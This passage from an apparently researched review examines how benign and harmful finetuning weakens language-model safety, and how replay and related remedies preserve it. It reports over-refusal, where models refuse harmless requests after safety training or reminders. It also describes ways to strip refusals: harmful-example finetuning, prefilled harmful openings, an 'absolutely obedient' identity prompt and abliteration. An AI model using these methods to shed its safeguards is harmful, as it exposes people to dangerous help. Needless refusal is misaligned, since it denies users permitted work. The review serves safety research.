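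A fact is erased from a model when the final weights $\theta'$ contain no information about it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 as an example. If altering a model erases this fact, nobody can tell from $\theta'$ whether the model comes from our world or from one where the founding happened in 1949 and developers trained and altered the model in the same way. In symbols, $I(\theta'; Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the true answer and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so researchers look for traces of the lost ability by changing the prompt, retraining briefly, or reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer.

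### Inferring the task from the prompt

A prompt rarely specifies completely what the user wants. In 2023 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that a language model implicitly infers the task from the prompt, and that finetuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. A simple version of the idea is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, k)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $k$ a possible task. Finetuning can change the first factor, the choice of task, and leave the second alone. Suppose a model treats a French sentence as something to translate 90% of the time, and translates correctly in 80% of those cases. Its score is 72%. If finetuning on maths cuts the 90% to 10%, the score falls to 8%, although the model translates as well as ever when it tries.

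A prompt that looks unlike the finetuning data should then bring the ability back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha's finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. The idea would also explain the behaviour of the Llama model that may have been treating ordinary requests as number puzzles. If a prompt restores an ability, that is strong evidence the ability survived, because prompting changes no weights. Failed prompts are only weak evidence that it was erased, since nobody can try every prompt.

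### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on statements giving the birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city of 100,000 fictitious people. Because the facts were invented, they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. They then finetuned it to answer questions about the same people, and finally finetuned it on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

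To check whether the facts had survived, they finetuned copies of the model for one pass on questions about half of the original people, about 50,000 in all, and tested them on the other half. One fictitious person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so this retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not teach it the missing answers. After retraining, copies taken during the first 150 steps of training on the new people scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of that training scored 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply it to a particular kind of question.

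Palit and colleagues worked out how new facts can hide old ones. They trained a model on two sets of fictitious people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, so that no hometown in A was also a hometown in B. Then they finetuned it on facts about new people, with answers from B's list. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, even though the finetuning data included no one from A, and later declined slowly.

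Let $z_a(t)$ be the scores that the model gives to the possible answers for an old fact $a$ after training time $t$. The change in these scores has two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all of A's facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change, specific to one fact. Early in finetuning, every new example pushes the model towards B's list. Questions about hometowns share most of their wording, so the push also affects the model's answers about people in A. When Palit and colleagues subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Because $c(t)$ is the same for everyone in A, subtracting it can't supply each person's hometown, so the hometowns must still have been stored in the model.

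The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, it leaves less room for the part of the activation that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this doesn't hurt performance on the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the facts, those parts point to the right answers and the shift weakens them, so training removes the shift.

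Recovery is less certain in a model pretrained on real text. Palit and colleagues finetuned OLMo 2 1B and tested it on facts it already knew. Recall collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities. It never recovered when they were about real products, probably because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. Removing the largest rank-one component of the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit requires the starting weights and partly undoes the finetuning, so it also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had learned some of the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones.

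Higher learning rates deepened the collapse, so some of the damage they do may be reversible. A shared shift that further training reverses might also explain why Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models regained safety in later passes through the data, but that is a guess.

### Fast recovery or fast relearning

A model may regain an ability quickly because it never lost it, or because the ability is easy to learn. Deeb and Roger point out that recovery time alone has no baseline for telling these apart. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, provided one. They pretrained small language models on simple stories, some with a plot twist, finetuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. With one of their three methods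 of removing twists, which they used at two learning rates, the models started level with the control. These are the shares of stories with a twist:

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then stopped (first learning rate) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Learned twists, then stopped (second learning rate) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

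In the first row, the share rose by 44 points in 30 steps, but the control rose by 19 points in the same time, so not all of the gain can be attributed to surviving ability. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a small sample of stories. However, the training loss also supports the conclusion that some ability survived, because it fell quickly in the models that had once written twists and never got as low in the baselines.

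Jain and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on retraining. Small letter-counting models stopped showing an old counting ability after finetuning at a low learning rate, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought it back. The researchers chose the neurons that most hindered the old task, but so few deletions are unlikely to have created the ability from nothing. They conclude that finetuning added a small "wrapper" over an intact ability.

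Zheng and colleagues used a stricter control for facts, retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others that nobody could guess from them. Deeb and Roger applied this control to unlearning, a kind of finetuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They used three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, then retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The models regained at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of this accuracy. Even so, if training designed to erase facts mostly hides them, ordinary finetuning of similar strength probably erases few.

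Refusal doesn't divide into independent facts in this way. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that made it identify as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. The safety behaviour may have resurfaced, or the model may have learned to refuse from the ten new examples. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to train a model of equal general ability, but with no previous safety training, on the same ten refusals. The same control would be useful when a robot policy quickly regains a lost skill.

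### Refusal in the first few tokens

Safety training may only suppress harmful answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their replies. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests.

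This is enough to make a model look safe, because the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can make the product very small by shrinking only the first factor. Once a model always opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning has almost no harmful continuations to penalise. Qi and colleagues tested the second factor by writing the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Supplying the first five tokens raised the harmful compliance rate of Llama 2 7B Chat to 42.1%, and supplying forty raised it to 57.0%.

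Finetuning therefore has to change very little to undo refusal. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 100 harmful examples, harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the predictions for the first few tokens changed most. That was a deliberate attack, but they think shallow refusals also contribute to the damage from benign data, which usually teach a model to start answering straight away. Safety training can also affect later parts of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 study, training in stages suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

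### Safety routing

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction in each chat model's activations that controls refusal. Removing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* builds on the idea that a model first detects harm and then, in its late layers, routes that information to a refusal. According to this account, benign finetuning disrupts the route but leaves the detection intact.

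The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it answered none of the harmful test requests. Full finetuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised its harmful compliance to 85.7%. Its MMLU score also fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, a loss of about a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers say that general ability declines less than safety. Qwen 2.5 7B supports this more clearly, since its harmful compliance rose from zero to 72.4% while its MMLU score fell by only three points.

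They next measured curvature and found that, in one matrix of the final layer, the largest curvature for refusals grew by a factor of 11.2 during benign finetuning, compared with 1.2 for science questions. They take this as a sign that the late route to refusal had become fragile. But they estimated curvature from the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal. That gradient is close to zero when the refusal is almost certain, and it tends to grow as the refusal becomes less likely. The higher curvature could therefore be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause.

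A logit lens was used to trace the refusal through the network, converting each layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. The margin at the start of the answer was the highest score of any refusal token minus the highest score of any compliance token. In the safe model, this margin became positive near the output. After benign finetuning, the refusal scores still rose through the layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher.

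They then copied activations from the safe model into the finetuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin, but this does little to locate the damage. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow that layer, so copying its activation is nearly the same as copying the safe model's first token, wherever the damage occurred. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that later layers moved the model back towards compliance. This is still uncertain, because those layers also used the finetuned model's own activations for the rest of the prompt.

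Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero after finetuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after finetuning on 5,000. The researchers report no comparison with a model that had never had safety training. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% without retraining. The researchers argue that the model's knowledge about safety must have survived, because a fixed phrase adds none.

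Qi and colleagues' results for base models undermine that argument. Base Llama 2 7B complied with 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had no safety training to preserve. It had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way don't usually go on to help.

Finding a harm signal in the activations doesn't show that the model acts on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The harm was far easier to read from the activations at the marker than from those at the answer's own tokens. A signal that is clearest at an inserted marker may have little influence on an answer written without one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) tested this more directly in a multilingual model. The model's middle layers contained a readable harm signal,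 but in every layer the change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to that signal. The effect of adding the harm signal at layer 10 died out before the output. This supports the idea that detection and refusal are separate, so a model that keeps its ability to detect harm may still not refuse.

Failing to find knowledge in a model's activations does not prove that the knowledge was erased. Deeb and Roger note that probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) did poorly on models that had undergone one kind of unlearning, yet jailbreaks could still extract the knowledge.

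### Detection and refusal in audio models

Audio models seem to offer a cleaner way to separate detection from refusal. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) finetuned three models that answer spoken questions: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. In each, an encoder turns sound into vectors for a language model. Roh et al. froze the encoder and trained only the language model, using LoRA.

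Kimi-Audio's compliance with harmful requests rose the most, from 4.62% to 87.12% of 520 spoken requests. The researchers had finetuned it on harmless factual questions, choosing the quarter whose wording was closest to that of harmful requests. Finetuning on a random quarter raised the rate only to 5.38%. When they added café noise to the selected training recordings, the finetuned model complied with 0.96% of the requests, so the 87.12% figure depends heavily on details of the training data. On the same test, the highest rates for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni were 32.12% and 37.69%.

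To look for suppressed refusal, Roh and colleagues averaged the activations for requests that the original model refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. They then measured how far each finetuned model's activations pointed in this direction. The table gives approximate values for layer 26:

| Model and finetuning data | Refusal signal before | After | Harmful compliance before | After |
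|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, closest 25%, speech | 186 | 34 | 7.7% | 20.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, closest 75%, speech | 186 | 8 | 7.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, closest 25%, speech | 310 | 37 | 0.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, closest 25%, text | 310 | 42 | 0.2% | 16.4% |

The signal fell in every case, but it predicted behaviour poorly. Qwen2.5-Omni lost almost 90% of its signal after training on speech, yet it still complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Its refusal direction is also unreliable, because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so one of the two averages came from a single example. Roh and colleagues did not measure the signal in Kimi-Audio, the model with the largest loss of safety.

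A weaker signal along a fixed direction could also mean that the model now represents refusal differently. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction itself drifts during instruction finetuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) therefore distinguishes two ways a model can lose safety. Its activations can move away from the part of activation space that produces refusals, or that part itself can change.

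Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing. Their evidence that the models still detected harm is mainly that the encoders were frozen and so produce the same vectors as before. But an encoder can preserve the sound of a request without detecting that it is harmful. That detection may happen in the language model, which the finetuning changed.

Roh and colleagues' experiment with written instructions is better evidence. They told the finetuned models to refuse harmful requests, and the share of harmful requests the models complied with fell from 65.58% to zero in one version of Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The paper doesn't report whether the models still answered harmless requests under the same instruction. If they did, they must still have been able to tell harmful requests from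 harmless ones. If they didn't, the instruction may have made them refuse more of everything.

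## Surveys of finetuned models that people use

The experiments described so far mostly tested models that researchers had finetuned themselves. Outside research, developers choose their own data and settings, and may combine supervised training with preference training or direct edits to the weights. Surveys compare each model released by such developers with a general-purpose counterpart.

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026), Khan, Winecoff and colleagues tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models, open models finetuned under controlled conditions, and the starting models for comparison. Benign finetuning often changed safety scores substantially, but in no consistent direction. Models frequently became safer on some benchmarks and less safe on others.

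Some of this disagreement makes sense, because Khan and colleagues used both general safety benchmarks and benchmarks for particular fields. A general benchmark might include requests for help with malware, while a medical one might include requests to recommend a dangerous dose. Finetuning on clinical notes could easily change the model's responses to these requests in different ways. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that even two lists of general harmful requests can give conflicting results for the same model.

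One response is to average over many tests. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) combines refusal rates from seven benchmarks into one score and counts refusals of harmless requests separately. The average depends less on any single benchmark, but it can hide the contradictions that Khan and colleagues found, since a model that gained 20 points on one benchmark and lost 20 on another would appear unchanged.

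### Medical models in a simulated hospital

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 released medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine, and wrote commands for a simulated robot in a patient's room. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

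Only seven of the 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. The medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 45% of the time if medical finetuning had no effect. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion, so the direction of the change can differ even within one developer's model family.

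Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out an average effect of several points in either direction. Many of the medical models came from the Llama family, and every Llama model in the study had a violation rate above 60%. Finetuning can't make a model much less safe if it already obeys most harmful instructions, so this test may understate the damage finetuning could do to a safer model.

Nakao and Takemoto also tested the 17 least safe models in their wider study with a reminder in the prompts to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. MedGemma 4B began to refuse nearly everything, and its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. The finetuned audio models that obeyed an instruction to refuse harmful requests may also have begun to refuse harmless ones.

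### Public versions of a small Llama model

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) surveyed less prominent models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. They found about 2,700 models tagged as derived from four small open models, and a keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. They then used a language model to check whether each model's documentation described its task, training method, dataset and safety. From the best-documented models, they picked a varied set by hand, including some whose makers had deliberately weakened safety.

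They tested the selected models on prompts from 15 benchmarks. These are the changes for seven versions of Llama 3.2 1B, compared with Meta's own chat version. The scores are in points, and a minus sign always means a worse result:

| Model | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
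| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

All seven models got worse at knowledge and reasoning, and six became less safe on general harmful requests, mostly by a few points. Three of those six scored as safer on cyber misuse, but this may be because they had become worse at programming, and so less able to help an attacker, rather than because their judgement had improved. In a second group, based on Qwen 3 1.7B, safety on general harmful requests did not fall on average, and the main loss was that the models refused more harmless requests.

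For the Llama group, Han and Takahashi report mean declines of 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse, but they mistakenly count Meta's base model as an eighth finetuned model. The base model came before the chat version, so it can't have lost anything the chat version learned. Without it, the mean declines are 3.1 and 0.6 points. If Aegis-SFT-DPO is also excluded, cyber misuse shows a mean gain of 4.3 points.

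Aegis-SFT-DPO may not have lost any safety either. Its scores are close to those of the base model, which was 17.5 points worse than the chat version on harmful requests and 34.5 points worse on cyber misuse. Its maker may have started from the base model, in which case it never had Meta's safety training. The "Abliterated" model's safety score fell by only 1.9 points, even though that name is commonly given to models whose makers have deliberately removed refusals. Either the removal mostly failed, or the chat version seldom refused these requests in the first place, or the tests are not sensitive to lost refusals. In the last case, the tests could miss accidental losses too.

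### How much scores vary by chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score changes when nothing important about the finetuning has changed. They finetuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested these copies on SORRY-Bench.

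In the most extreme case, harmful compliance in Llama after four passes through Dolly was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this variation came from the test itself. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.7, the same finetuned Llama model once refused a request to insult Asian students and scolded the user, and another time wrote xenophobic abuse. Results from repeated tests of the same model generally varied more after finetuning than before.

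Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the finetuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one finetuned copy might have reached the opposite conclusion.

SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, so by a rough calculation, random variation in the replies can give a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points for one model and 3.4 for the difference between two. A five-point change between one test before finetuning and one after could therefore be chance. Larger test sets and repeated tests reduce this error.

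Whether variation between seeds counts as noise depends on the question. If a hospital wants to know whether the model it has downloaded is safe, the seed's effect is a real property of that model, and only the variation between repeated tests is noise. Both are noise to a researcher studying how finetuning on Dolly changes Llama. A survey normally has only one finished copy of each model, so it can assess that copy much better than the dataset or method used to make it.

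In Fraser and colleagues' experiment, average harmful compliance rose substantially for both models on both datasets, so noise does not account for the damage. Compliance stayed high or rose further with more training passes, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually saw it fall. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose far less, which fits the evidence that on-policy data cause less forgetting.

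Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in their paper lead to the base versions. If they used the base versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer requests at all, rather than from losing a tendency to refuse. The evidence about noise doesn't depend on which versions they used.

Fraser and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, and on average it became safer, unlike the GPT-3.5 Turbo models that Qi and colleagues finetuned in 2023. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the finetuned model became available, and they suspect that OpenAI also applied other safeguards. The finetuned GPT-4o-mini still gave some worse answers than before. One version wrote a threat to kill someone for voting, which a count of refusals alone would not have revealed. The researchers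 saw nothing like this threat from the starting model.

Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each figure came from 1,000 answers, the counts would be 4 and 9, and chance often produces a gap of that size. The study dealt with this by creating changes of known strength, finetuning two models on medical advice and varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, with far larger changes than training on correct advice. Models finetuned on correct advice are a useful baseline because they show how much scores change when the data are harmless.

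### Why surveys give a more mixed picture

Both surveys and controlled experiments have found that a finetuned model can be less safe than its starting model, and that general ability often falls too. They differ mainly in how consistently safety declines. Qi and colleagues found a decline on every benign dataset they tried, while the medical models in Nakao and Takemoto's survey split evenly. More recent controlled experiments, including those on training in several languages, also have mixed results, so the surveys differ most from the early experiments.

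One likely reason is that developers of released models do more than run supervised finetuning on a single dataset. A medical developer may include examples of refusing dangerous requests or add a stage of preference training, and either could make the model safer. Researchers often don't know exactly what the developer did, so their surveys can't separate these causes or confirm that the training data were harmless. A survey can show that a released medical model is less safe than its counterpart, but attributing the difference to benign finetuning requires an experiment with known data, which is why the controlled models in Khan and colleagues' set are valuable.

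The choice of models may also bias the results. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that they favoured well-documented models. Developers who document their work may take more care over safety, which would make the average public model look better than it is. But the deliberately unsafe models in the set would make ordinary finetuning look worse than it is. Models that companies finetune for internal use never reach a public site, and nobody knows whether they resemble public models.

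Cisco's *Fine Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* reports that, in the company's own tests, finetuned models were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks as the original. This adds little to the evidence above, because Cisco sells security products for AI and so has a commercial interest in the result, and because resistance to jailbreaks is a different measure from refusal of plain requests.

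### Does testing the starting model cover its descendants?

Developers usually test the safety of a general-purpose model before they release it. Khan and colleagues argue that relying on those tests assumes that safety survives later finetuning. That assumption can fail even if finetuning does no harm on average. If half of the models finetuned from a starting model become safer and half become less safe, testing the starting model poorly predicts the safety of any one of them. The remedy is to test each model again after finetuning, both on tasks like those it will perform and on harmful requests from outside its field. Seth and colleagues note that the developer who finetuned the model is usually best placed to do this.

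European Union rules on general-purpose AI models seldom place that duty on the developer who did the finetuning. The European Commission's guidelines on these rules, published on 18 July 2025, are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't know or estimate the original model's training computation, the guidelines supply fallback thresholds.

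Even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that finetuning by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computation it uses, because the guidelines treat it as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that this high threshold exempts most finetuning. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens. Full finetuning uses about as much computation per token as pretraining, so a company would have to finetune the model on about 2 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. One pass through 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 25 million tokens, about 80,000 times fewer. Yet Qi and colleagues weakened Llama 2's refusals with a dataset of roughly 50,000 examples.

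The amount of computation used in finetuning is thus a poor indicator of whether a model's safety has changed. Lawyers writing on Technology's Legal Edge have seen capabilities change materially after finetuning on fairly small datasets, and they advise companies to consider carefully whether a change is significant. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, and these may apply to a finetuned model in a medical product. But a company that finetunes a chatbot for ordinary customer service would not normally become a model provider under the guidelines, even if the chatbot stopped refusing harmful requests.

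## Trials of remedies that change the training data or the loss

The ordinary supervised loss rewards only the new answers. To preserve a model's old behaviour, a developer can add training data that exercise that behaviour, penalise changes to it, or replace the new answers with ones closer to what the model would have written. Any of these remedies may slow learning of the new task, and those aimed at safety may also teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

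### Replaying general data

Replay mixes earlier training data into the new training, as OpenAI did to protect InstructGPT's abilities. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tested how much earlier data is enough in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five small language models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on web text, then finetuned each on 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers, emails and computer code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text in the mixture from zero to 5%. From each of the 1,500 runs, they kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on unseen text of the kind used for finetuning.

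They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, and found that a simple formula predicts it:

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{T^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $T$ is the number of distinct new tokens, $N$ the number of weights and $p$ the share of replayed text. The other constants depend on the kind of new text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with model size, and replay has the same effect as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger. For a set of maths problems, $B$ was 9,135 and $\alpha$ was 0.74, so 1% replay is equivalent to making the model 92 times larger and cuts the middle term by a factor of about 28. For Wikipedia, which is more like the pretraining text and caused less forgetting, 1% replay only halves that term. The constant $E$, about 0.05, remains even with replay. Bethune and colleagues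 attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one at the end of pretraining.

Replay barely worsened performance on the new text, and it sometimes helped small models with little new text learn it better. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) measured this benefit. With the best share of replay, models learned as much as they would have from 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much maths or 1.09 times as much code.

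The 1% figure was measured on small base models using loss on web text, which doesn't show whether a chat model still follows instructions or refuses harmful requests. The replayed text also has to be varied. In one run, 1% amounted to about 600,000 tokens. In long runs that replayed text from a much smaller pool, the model memorised that text and forgot more of everything else.

Most people who finetune a released chat model can't replay its instruction data because the developer hasn't published it. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the model itself to generate a substitute. They gave Llama 3 70B Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible user request. They collected 100,000 requests this way, had three models each write three answers to every request,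 scored all nine and kept the best. They then trained Llama on a mixture of 83% generated data and 17% medical questions.

The model finetuned with synthetic replay data averaged 39.2 on four general benchmarks, compared with 39.0 before finetuning. Replacing the synthetic data with one of eight public instruction sets lowered the average to between 35.9 and 38.8. With the worst public set, the score on hard maths problems fell from 23.3 to 15.4. General data made up most of the training in every run, so poorly matched replay data probably caused much of this forgetting.

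The trial has no run without replay and no medical scores, so it doesn't show how much the model would have forgotten otherwise or how much the remedy reduced its medical skill. Ding and Wang also used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which Lin and colleagues found prevents much of the loss without any replay.

### Replaying safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested how many safety examples a model needs. They finetuned three base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies. Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or roughly 3% of the data, made its replies much less harmful. Even with 2,000, general benchmark scores hardly changed: on a reading test, for example, the model scored 77.1%, compared with 77.2% with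 none.

With 2,000 examples, however, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions ("How do I…") were also less reliable at refusing the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a guide to…").

These base models had no safety training, so the experiment shows how to add refusals but not how to preserve them. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) finetuned the chat models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. In each round, they mixed 500 safety examples with 5,000 task examples. Of the safety examples, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers.

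They used these examples in two ways, separately and together. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + a\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$ is the supervised loss on the supplied safety answers, and $f$ stands for the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The last term, averaged over tokens, keeps these scores close to those of the starting model $\theta_0$. Setting $a$ or $b$ to zero switches one of the signals off.

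Training Mistral on the supplied answers lowered harmful compliance by 51.1 points relative to the starting model, but raised needless refusals by 53.4 points on a difficult test. Training it to match the starting model's scores lowered harmful compliance by only 5.4 points and raised needless refusals by 5.1. Using both signals led to fewer needless refusals than using the supplied answers alone. The same contrast appeared in Llama, and performance on the new tasks was similar throughout.

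Bianchi and colleagues had suspected that models refuse harmless requests partly because the training data contains too few harmless requests that look suspicious. Such requests made up 30% of the replay set here, yet needless refusals were still a severe problem. Training on supplied refusals evidently added to Mistral's caution as well as preserving what it already had. Score matching comes closer to only preserving the starting model's behaviour, including its willingness to answer some harmful requests.

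*Unforgotten Safety* also supports score matching on safety examples. This method, known as dark experience replay, was the best of six continual-learning methods at keeping models safe while they learned new tasks.

Safety examples may not be enough when a model goes through several rounds of finetuning. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and compared several remedies under the same LoRA settings:

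| Method | Safety score | Score on the new tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| Vaccine | 58.9 | 58.6 | 44.5 |
| 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

The 10% mixture prevented less than half of the fall in safety. One reason may be that the safety score averages a refusal rate, a truthfulness test and a bias test. Losing every refusal would lower the score by at most 33.3 points, but ordinary finetuning lowered it by 47.8. Truthfulness or fairness must therefore have declined too, and examples of refusals wouldn't necessarily protect those.

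### Penalties on changes to the weights

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old data during finetuning. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier behaviour:

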